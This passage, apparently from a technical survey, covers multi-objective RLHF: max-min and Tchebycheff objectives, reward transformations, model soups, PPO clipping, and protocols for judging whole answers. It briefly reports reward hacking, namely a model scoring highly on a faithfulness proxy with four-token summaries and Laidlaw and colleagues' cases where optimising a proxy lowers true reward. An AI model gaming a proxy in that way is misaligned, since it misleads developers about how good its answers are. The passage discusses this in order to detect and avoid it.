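At p = −∞, the user's utility is the lower of the average rewards. For this case, Xiong and Singh compared MOPO with max-min RLHF, which trains directly to maximise the lowest average, and claimed an advantage for MOPO. On harmlessness and humour, however, max-min RLHF's lower average was 1.146 and MOPO's was 1.097, a small difference in favour of max-min RLHF. MOPO's clearer benefit is that changing the importance weights does not require training a new model.

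Training for the lowest average still leads to a weighted-sum policy when there is a KL penalty. The lowest of several averages equals the smallest weighted sum that any choice of μ can give, because the smallest sum puts all the weight on the lowest average. The problem can therefore be written as

max over π of min over μ of μ₁R₁(π) + … + μ_N R_N(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expression is concave in the policy's probabilities and linear in μ, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped by the minimax theorem. The max-min policy is then the best policy for one set of reward weights, the set that makes the best achievable penalised score lowest.

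The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty turns that score into a function of the weights alone:

F(μ) = β · average over x of log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp((μ₁r₁(x, y) + … + μ_N r_N(x, y))/β)

F is convex, and its slope with respect to μ_k is the average of reward k under the current weighted-sum policy. A developer can therefore minimise F by repeatedly moving weight from rewards with higher averages to those with lower averages. Since any local minimum of F is also a global minimum, this is easier than searching over weights without slope information, at least when each weighted-sum problem can be solved accurately.

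For example, suppose two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rewards, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.5. With equal weights, both answers get the same weighted score, so training leaves the model unchanged and the lower of the two average rewards is 0.2. With max-min training, the model gives each answer half the time, which raises the lower average to 0.5. A weighted sum with weights of about 0.15 and 0.85 produces the same policy.

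The result depends on where each reward's zero point is set. If the second reward model's scores are all 0.2 higher, the max-min policy gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. No one could tell from human comparisons which version of the scores is right.

Max-min training can also focus mostly on a reward that hardly responds. If one average can rise only from 0.30 to 0.31 while another could rise from 0.4 to 0.9, the objective gives no credit for the larger improvement. That is correct for a user whose utility really is the lower average, but a user who only wanted a reasonable balance could miss a large gain in one reward for a tiny gain in the other.

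### Measuring shortfalls from an ideal

Tchebycheff scalarisation gives each reward an ideal level, z_k, which is usually the best average that any model can achieve on that reward alone. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall w_k(z_k − R_k), where R_k is the current average and w_k the reward's importance. The smooth version replaces the maximum with

τ · log(exp(w₁(z₁ − R₁)/τ) + … + exp(w_N(z_N − R_N)/τ))

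As the constant τ approaches zero, this becomes the largest shortfall. At high values of τ, it behaves like an ordinary weighted sum.

In each small training step, smooth Tchebycheff scoring acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on how far each reward's average falls short of its ideal. Suppose both ideals are 1, the current averages are 0.9 and 0.5, and each w_k is 0.5. The second reward gets 88% of the weight when τ = 0.1 and 55% when τ = 1. Its weight then falls as its average catches up with the first.

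Arbitrary constants added to a reward affect this rule less than they affect a minimum or a p-norm. Adding 10 to every score on one reward raises both z_k and R_k by 10, so the shortfall does not change. The same holds if the constant varies between prompts, as long as both averages use the same prompts.

The ideal level replaces the missing zero as the reference point, so mistakes in setting it matter. In Lu and Jiang's test of faithfulness, a model earned a very high score by exploiting the proxy with four-token summaries. If the ideal were set at that score, the objective would treat every full-length summary as seriously unfaithful and keep pushing the model toward shorter ones. A developer could instead set the ideal at a level that human reviewers judge good enough, but this requires collecting another kind of data.

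A per-answer version needs a separate ideal for each prompt, for the same reason that a per-answer minimum needs a separate reference level. A single ideal for the whole dataset would make every answer to a hard prompt look worse than answers to easy ones.

### A library of possible users

The methods so far assume that the developer knows the form of the utility. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead build a library of non-linear utility functions and train one model to follow whichever function the user picks. Each function is a small neural network that takes an answer's proxy scores and returns a single value. The researchers force the network's weights to be non-negative, so a higher proxy score never lowers the value. They also add one hundredth of the average proxy score to the value, which makes every function strictly increasing.

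Training increases the distance between each function and its closest neighbour in the library so that the functions don't become near copies. One part of this distance compares their values at random points, and the other compares their slopes. Two functions might give balanced answers almost the same value but have different slopes, which would favour raising different scores next.

Cheng and colleagues then label each training answer with the number of the utility function that ranks it highest against a reference set of answers. For example, an answer that is very funny but only moderately helpful might be in the top 5% under one function and the top 40% under another, so it gets the first function's number. The model learns to reproduce the answer from the prompt followed by the label. In later rounds the model writes its own answers, and the researchers filter these for quality, label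 them and train on them as well.

Because ranking is done within each function, any increasing transformation of a function's output leaves its ranking unchanged, and no function determines a label simply because it returns larger numbers. The researchers also rescale the proxy scores by the lowest and highest values seen so far, which removes any constant added to the scores for all prompts. Constants that differ between prompts remain, and a single extreme score can change the scaling of every answer's score.

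The procedure differs from maximising a non-linear utility. In the first stage, the model copies every answer in the dataset, good or bad. Even a poor answer gets the label of the function that rates it highest, and the model learns to produce it for that label. Filtering in the later rounds should help, but it selects good answers from those the model already writes instead of training the model to maximise average utility.

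Cheng and colleagues prove that the model follows a distributionally Pareto-optimal policy for the selected label, meaning that no other policy has a better distribution of scores. But the proof assumes that the model already maximises the average value of each function when given its label, so it shows why such a model would be desirable, not that the training produces one.

Users can choose a function in two ways. They can score a few example answers, and the system picks the function whose values come closest to their scores. This method could represent a preference for answers that are good in both respects, if the library contains a suitable function. Users can also state a target for each proxy, and the system picks the function that gives this target the highest value. This compares raw outputs across functions, which the labelling stage avoided, so for most users the system could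 pick a function that returns high values for almost everything.

The user study is one of the few tests in which people judged whether single answers met two goals together. Twelve volunteers compared UC-MOA's answers to five prompts with those from Rewards-in-Context, which writes numerical reward targets into the prompt. Without knowing which system wrote which answer, they chose the one that better met the goals of humour and helpfulness together. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes.

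Cheng and colleagues report that a binomial test gives a probability below 0.001 for a result this uneven if the systems were equally good. That test treats the 60 votes as independent, but twelve people judging the same pair of answers are likely to agree. If all twelve agreed on every prompt, there would in effect be only five observations, and the probability of one system winning all five would be 0.0625. The study shows that these volunteers preferred UC-MOA's answers on most of these prompts, but it is weaker evidence about other prompts. It did not include a soup or a model trained on a weighted sum.

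Soups and weighted-sum training appear only in the automatic evaluation, which plots average rewards. UC-MOA's fronts lay outside those of the other methods in these plots. Training UC-MOA on the assistant task took 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 69.5 for soups and 726.5 for weighted-sum training at ten settings. UC-MOA therefore gave good average trade-offs with less compute. Since the plots average each proxy separately, they don't show whether the non-linear functions were responsible, or whether more answers were both funny and helpful.

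### Non-linear scores inside PPO

Some attempts to optimise non-linear objectives have failed for reasons related to the training algorithm. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) describe four such failures on simulated control tasks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They give no tables of results for these failures.

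PPO estimates an advantage for each sampled action, which is how much better the action did than expected. It raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. PPO keeps each update small by clipping, which means it stops pushing an action's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one has moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours.

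The first attempt combined the objectives' clipped scores L_i with a smooth maximum:

(1/τ) · log(exp(τω₁L₁) + … + exp(τω_N L_N))

where the ω_i are the user's weights. Ambadkar and colleagues intended this to concentrate training on the objective that was doing worst. With a large τ, the weights changed sharply between batches and training became unstable. With a small τ, the formula behaved like a weighted sum. They found no setting that worked across tasks.

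The second attempt added a bonus to the advantage. The bonus was the gap between the current estimated return and the return of a good policy found earlier. This gap is the same for every action in a given situation, so it gives no information about which action to take. When the researchers replaced the estimate with actual returns, the bonus depended on the action but became too noisy.

The third attempt used Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that maximises the product of everyone's gains above a minimum level. Each objective's weight was proportional to one divided by its estimated gain. If the true gain is 0.1 and the estimates vary between 0.05 and 0.15, the weight varies between 20 and about 7, so small estimation errors cause large swings in training. Limiting the weights reduced the swings, but the method then no longer followed the bargaining rule.

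The fourth attempt used a non-linear combination only for actions that PPO had not clipped. The set of clipped actions kept changing during training, which made the objective jump.

Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping limit is calibrated for fixed weights and becomes unsuitable under any transformation whose strength depends on the data. This plausibly explains instability, but it applies mainly to non-linearity inside an update. The score L_i in the smooth maximum measures how much the current update has improved objective i, not how well the objective is doing overall. At the start of each update, all the L_i are near zero because advantages average about zero, so the formula cannot identify an objective that has fallen behind. Later in the update, maximising the formula as written favours the objective that has gained the most, which is the reverse of the stated aim.

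A utility of averages can avoid this problem. Between updates, the developer measures the average rewards, calculates the utility's slopes at those averages, and uses them as fixed weights while PPO runs, so PPO optimises an ordinary weighted sum. The Nash bargaining attempt estimated weights for each situation, but a utility of averages needs only one set for the whole policy. Ambadkar and colleagues tried a single overall estimate and found that it stabilised the weights, but rejected it because the weights no longer adapted.

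The failures are even less relevant to per-answer utilities for language models, because the developer can compute the utility from each complete answer's scores and pass it to PPO as a single reward without changing the algorithm. Training can still suffer from noisy or extreme rewards, as it would with a steep logarithm or a p-norm near zero.

Ambadkar and colleagues obtained large improvements while keeping linear weights. Their method clips each objective separately and then adds the results. Suppose an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9 on two equally weighted objectives, and its probability has already risen past the clipping limit. Adding the advantages first gives +0.05, so PPO clips the action and it contributes nothing to the update. Clipping first removes only the positive part, and the negative part pushes the probability back down with a strength of 0.45.

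On a simulated humanoid robot, adding the objectives before clipping gave a hypervolume of 1.50 (in units of 100,000; higher is better). Standardising each objective before adding, as GDPO does for language models, raised it to 2.67, and clipping each objective separately raised it to 3.76. The gains on two other robots were much smaller, from 1.23 to 1.30 and from 1.53 to 1.91. A poor front from weighted-sum training can therefore result from the order of operations in the algorithm. It makes sense to rule out that cause before moving to a non-linear objective, although the gains may differ in language models.

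### Transforming rewards before adding them

Another approach changes each reward first and then trains on the sum. The objective for a single answer becomes

μ₁f₁(r₁(x, y)) + … + μ_N f_N(r_N(x, y))

where each f_k is a curve that the developer chooses. If the curve flattens at high scores, an extra point counts for more when the score is low, so a weakness on one reward is harder to offset with strength on another.

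In the three-answer example, the plain sum ranks A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) above C = (0.4, 0.4). If f(r) is log(r + 0.1), the totals are −2.21 for both A and B and −1.39 for C, so the balanced answer C now ranks first. With equal weights and β = 0.1 as before, training raises C's probability to 0.968, almost the same as it reaches when training on each answer's lower score.

The result depends on the choice of 0.1, though. Adding 1 to all the original scores would change the totals to 0.84 for A and B and 0.81 for C, so the specialised answers would score higher again. C scores higher than A and B when the number added inside the logarithm is below 0.8, and lower when it is above. Preference data don't determine such constants, so the transformation needs a reference point from somewhere else.

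Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the score of their reference answer, y_ref, and replace each reward with

log σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y_ref))

σ is again the logistic function, and the subtraction cancels any constant added to all the reward model's scores for that prompt. If the judgements are independent, the sum of these terms is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats the reference on every property.

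Far below the reference, the curve is nearly straight, with a slope of 1. The slope falls to 0.5 at the reference and to about 0.05 three points above it. Training therefore strongly rewards improving weak answers and gives little reward for improving those that already beat the reference comfortably.

The reference has to be at a sensible level, and the scores have to differ enough for the curve to matter. The table gives the sum of the transformed scores for A and C. In the last two rows, all the scores are multiplied by ten.

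| Scores of A and C | Reference score on each reward | Total for A | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | −1.35 | −1.39 |
| (10, 0) and (4, 4) | 4 | −4.02 | −1.39 |
| (10, 0) and (4, 4) | 10 | −10.69 | −12.00 |

In the first row, the scores are so close together that the curve between them is nearly straight, and A stays slightly ahead. In the second row, the balanced answer wins clearly. In the third, the reference is as good as the best specialised answer on both rewards, so almost every score falls on the straight part of the curve and the transformation behaves like the plain sum. A reference set too high can therefore remove the preference for balance.

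This approach suits users with diminishing returns, and users who want each answer to be reasonably good on every property. It can approximate a required minimum if the curve is very steep below the threshold and flat above it, but a large enough gain elsewhere may still offset a violation unless the curve falls without limit. It cannot represent preferences where one goal's importance depends on another, such as wanting detail only when an answer is accurate, because each curve depends on a single reward. It also cannot account for a quality that no proxy measures.

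The transformation applies to individual answers, so it is the wrong choice for someone who cares only about average rewards. In the three-answer example, training on the logarithms leaves the lower of the two averages at about 0.403, compared with 0.484 after training on the plain equal-weight sum.

The transformed rewards still combine linearly, so the results for weighted sums and soups apply to them too. For a policy stored as a table, a developer could train one expert on log(r₁ + 0.1) and another on log(r₂ + 0.1). The midpoint of their weights would give the balanced answer 96.8% of the time, exactly as joint training does, compared with 15.5% for the midpoint of experts trained on the original rewards. Weight interpolation can therefore serve some per-answer users if the developer transforms the rewards before training the experts.

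Each expert would give the balanced answer about 0.04% of the time and the other expert's favourite answer about 4 times in 100 billion. As with multi-objective decoding, the result depends on these probabilities being accurate, but both answers would rarely appear in the samples used to train a language model.

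## How can one test whether a linear combination is good enough?

The developer can have people or a separate model judge complete answers by the user's own criterion, then check whether the combined model beats simpler alternatives on those judgements. Most papers instead plot average proxy rewards. If the proxies are sound, such a plot is enough for a user whose utility depends only on the averages, but not for one who judges each answer separately.

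### Two models at the same point

Suppose one model alternates between answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) for helpfulness and safety, while another scores (0.5, 0.5) every time. Both average (0.5, 0.5), so they share a point on a plot of average scores. If the user values each answer by its lower score, each of the first model's answers is worth 0 and each of the second's is worth 0.5.

Hypervolume has the same limitation, because researchers calculate it from the points on the plot. It also depends on which methods they compare. *Which Preferences to Train On?* measures the volume between the front and a reference point. For each reward, the paper sets this point slightly below the worst average of any compared method, so adding one very poor method changes every method's hypervolume. The paper's other main measure averages the weighted sum over a grid of reward weights, so it covers only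 users with linear preferences.

Separate pass rates for each goal also fail to show how many answers meet every goal. If 80% of answers are harmless and 80% are helpful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports average helpfulness, average harmlessness and the share of harmless answers, all measured with the reward and cost models that guided training. *MPO* (2025) reports win rates for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, plus a minimum. This appears to be the lowest of the three overall win rates; if so, it would not distinguish the alternating model from the balanced one.

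*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) follows a typical procedure. It samples 2,000 test prompts, generates answers under different user weights and plots the average score on each reward. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o rates whole answers from 1 to 10, but for general quality rather than by any particular user's criterion.

### A protocol that scores whole answers

In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the test a per-answer user needs. They randomly assign four preferences to each of 945 queries, and a language model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. They report the average score, the share of answers that score at least 3 on all four preferences, and the lowest score. The table shows three of their results for Llama-3.2-1B, with GPT-4o as the judge.

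| Method | Average score | Answers meeting all four preferences | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.78 | 21% | 1.69 |
| Linear Alignment | 2.78 | 37% | 2.11 |
| Preferences written in the prompt | 3.07 | 31% | 2.00 |

The first two methods have the same average, but the second meets all four preferences far more often. Although the third has the highest average, the second is the best choice for a user who needs all four preferences met.

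Linear Alignment adjusts the next-token probabilities as the model writes and, despite its name, does not train on a weighted sum. None of these methods changes the network's weights, so the table shows why whole-answer scores matter but does not test soups or weighted-sum training. When Luo and colleagues vary the balance between humour and helpfulness, they go back to plotting reward-model scores.

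The volunteers in Cheng and colleagues' study also judged whole answers, voting for the one that better met both goals. But the five prompts asked the assistant to be "either funny or helpful", so they weren't an ideal test for a user who always wants both.

### Collecting the judgements

The first step is to decide what counts as one outcome. Mertens and colleagues distinguish applying the utility to a complete episode from applying it at every step and adding up the results. The second approach suits cases where a single step can be dangerous on its own. For example, the helpfulness of a tutoring conversation may only be clear at the end, but one dangerous message could be enough to fail it. The judge then needs a rule that covers both helpfulness and danger.

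The developer should write down this rule, including the level an answer must reach to pass, before seeing any results. Judges should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should not be the reward models used in training. If a language model does most of the judging, people should check a sample of its decisions.

With 500 answers and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Detecting rare failures takes many more answers. A model that gives a dangerous answer 0.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 500.

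### Checking the weighted sum before training

Next, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the reference model and has them judged. According to Lu and Jiang's covariance law, the average within-prompt covariance between these judgements and the proposed weighted sum predicts whether a small training step will help.

Pooling answers from different prompts can give the correlation between the weighted sum and true utility the wrong sign. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have weighted sums of 8 and 9 and true utilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Two answers to a hard prompt have weighted sums of 2 and 3 and true utilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Across all four answers the correlation is 0.95, because both measures are higher on the easy prompt. But training can only change which answer the model gives to each prompt, and training on the weighted sum would favour the worse answer to both.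 The average covariance within prompts is therefore negative, at −0.025.

This affects how developers should use the well-known definition of a good proxy in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). The definition requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions of a base policy, which here is the reference model. If each prompt is a situation and each answer an action, the example above meets the definition easily, even though a small training step would lower the true utility.

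The developer can reuse the judged samples for every choice of reward weights, since only one covariance per proxy is needed. The samples also allow a rough test of stronger optimisation. For each prompt, the developer picks the sampled answer with the highest weighted sum and looks up its judgement. Suppose these picks pass 60% of the time, random samples pass 50%, and 85% of prompts have at least one passing answer. The weighted sum then helps, but a better rule could gain up to 25 more percentage points from the same samples. Judge errors make that upper limit somewhat too high.

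A good result at this stage justifies a training run, but the trained policy still needs to be tested. In the earlier maths example, the short guess that eventually became dominant began with a probability of 1%. With 16 samples per prompt, about 85% of such prompts would show no short guess. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and language-model training, where the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. They call a result reward hacking when the true reward falls below that level, which is also a sensible minimum for the trained policy here.

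### Sweeping the settings

After training, the developer varies the interpolation weight λ for soups, or the reward weight μ for weighted-sum models, and has judges score each model's answers on the true objective. Proxy scores can help explain the results, but the developer shouldn't use them to choose the best model.

As the three-answer example showed, evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced outcomes. For a single prompt and two rewards, Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the two penalised averages move as the weight w on the first reward changes:

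speed = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

The variance is taken over the current policy's answers, so it is large while the policy still gives a mix of answers that suit different rewards and close to zero once it gives almost only one kind. Suppose two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. The speed is 7.07 at w = 0.5 and 0.54 at w = 0.7, so the same change in weight moves the outcome 13 times as far at w = 0.5.

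They tested SURF, their method for correcting the spacing, on Reddit summaries with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, giving it the same training budget as evenly spaced weights. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest. The ratio was 2.9 with SURF and 161 with soups. These ratios are noisy because each estimate came from only 64 prompts, and the standard deviation of SURF's ratio (5.35) was larger than its mean. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30 with SURF.

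A set of models can be evenly spaced and still be poor. In a simulated treasure hunt that trades treasure against travel time, the soups were almost perfectly evenly spaced, with a gap ratio of 1.04, but they lay well below the front.

SURF also evens out the proxy averages, but the true objective may peak within a narrow range of weights. A practical approach is to start with a coarse sweep, then add settings around the best model and between neighbouring models whose judged scores differ sharply.

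### How many training runs does each method need?

Soups need one training run per proxy, while weighted-sum training needs one per setting of the weights. Rame and colleagues estimated how many weighted-sum runs it takes to match soups made from two experts. They assumed that users' weights on two rewards were spread evenly between the extremes. For each user, they compared the best of eleven soups with the best of M weighted-sum models, averaging over every way to choose M from eleven evenly spaced weights. To match the soups, M had to be much larger than two, the number of runs the soups needed.

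That comparison somewhat favours soups, because ten of the 55 ways to choose two weights from eleven are neighbouring pairs such as 0.1 and 0.2, which few developers would choose if they wanted to serve every user. All the users had linear preferences, so the result doesn't show how many runs a user with a non-linear preference would need.

Weighted-sum training can use more compute than soups even after accounting for its larger number of runs. For ten preferences and two rewards on a summarisation task, Cheng and colleagues report 216.9 GPU hours for weighted-sum training and 15.9 for soups. Weighted-sum training therefore took nearly fourteen times as much compute, with only five times as many runs (ten against two).

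A basic test with N proxies needs N + 1 training runs, one for each expert and one for a model trained on the summed reward. Judging the answers can then require the most resources. Eleven soups with 500 answers each require 5,500 judgements, and a grid of 66 soups for three proxies requires 33,000. An automated judge could select the finalists for people to compare.

### Which models belong in the comparison?

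The list should include the reference model, every expert, a random choice between experts and at least one model trained on the summed reward. The summed-reward model should have the same KL penalty and a similar amount of training per run, or differences in training could explain the result.

When the user judges each answer separately, the developer can calculate the random choice's pass rate without generating new answers. If one expert passes 40% of the time and the other 50%, choosing each half the time passes 45%. A soup with equal coefficients that passes 47% does better than the random choice, but the developer should still deploy the second expert, which passes 50%. For a utility of averages, the developer instead averages the experts' scores on each proxy and then applies the utility.

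### Confirming the choice on fresh data

The best score in a sweep is usually too high, because the top-scoring model tends to be both good and lucky. Suppose every setting has a true pass rate of 50%, and the developer scores each one on a separate set of 500 answers. On average, the best of 11 settings will appear about 3.5 points better than it is, rising to about 5.3 points for 66 settings and 6.4 for 286. Using the same prompts for every model usually reduces this inflation, because the errors in their scores then tend to be correlated, but it doesn't remove it.

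The developer should therefore choose the setting on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Lu and Jiang divide each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The best checkpoint should also be chosen on the validation set. Their reported drops from peak accuracy are somewhat inflated because each peak is the highest of many test evaluations, although their definition of interference ignores drops within the noise.

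The final comparison should use the same fresh prompts for both models. Suppose the soup passes and the best alternative fails on 60 of 500 prompts, while the reverse happens on 35. The soup then leads by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. If each model had a separate set of prompts, the standard error would be about 3.2 and the result would be inconclusive.

### What the results indicate

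| Result on the true objective | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The best soup and the summed-reward model do about equally well, and both beat the reference model and every expert | A linear combination helps this user, and the cheaper method is enough |
| The summed-reward model clearly beats every soup | The weighted sum is useful, but averaging the networks loses part of the benefit |
| A soup does worse than the matching random choice between experts | Linear mode connectivity fails for the true objective |
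| One expert beats every combination | The other proxies add little for this user, or the combination gives up too much |
| Every trained model does worse than the reference model, though the proxies improve | The weighted sum favours the wrong answers, or the proxies miss something important |
| The covariance was positive before training, but the final model is worse | Training probably went too far, so an earlier checkpoint or a stronger KL penalty may help |

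Even the first result shows only that the linear combination beats the available alternatives. A model trained on a non-linear score could still do better, and the earlier test on sampled answers gives a rough idea of how much better.

When every trained model does worse than the reference model, the judged samples can help the developer find the cause. If the lower of an answer's proxy scores predicts the judgements within each prompt better than the weighted sum does, the developer can train on the lower score instead. If two answers to the same prompt have nearly identical scores on each proxy but judges consistently prefer one of them, the developer needs a new proxy.
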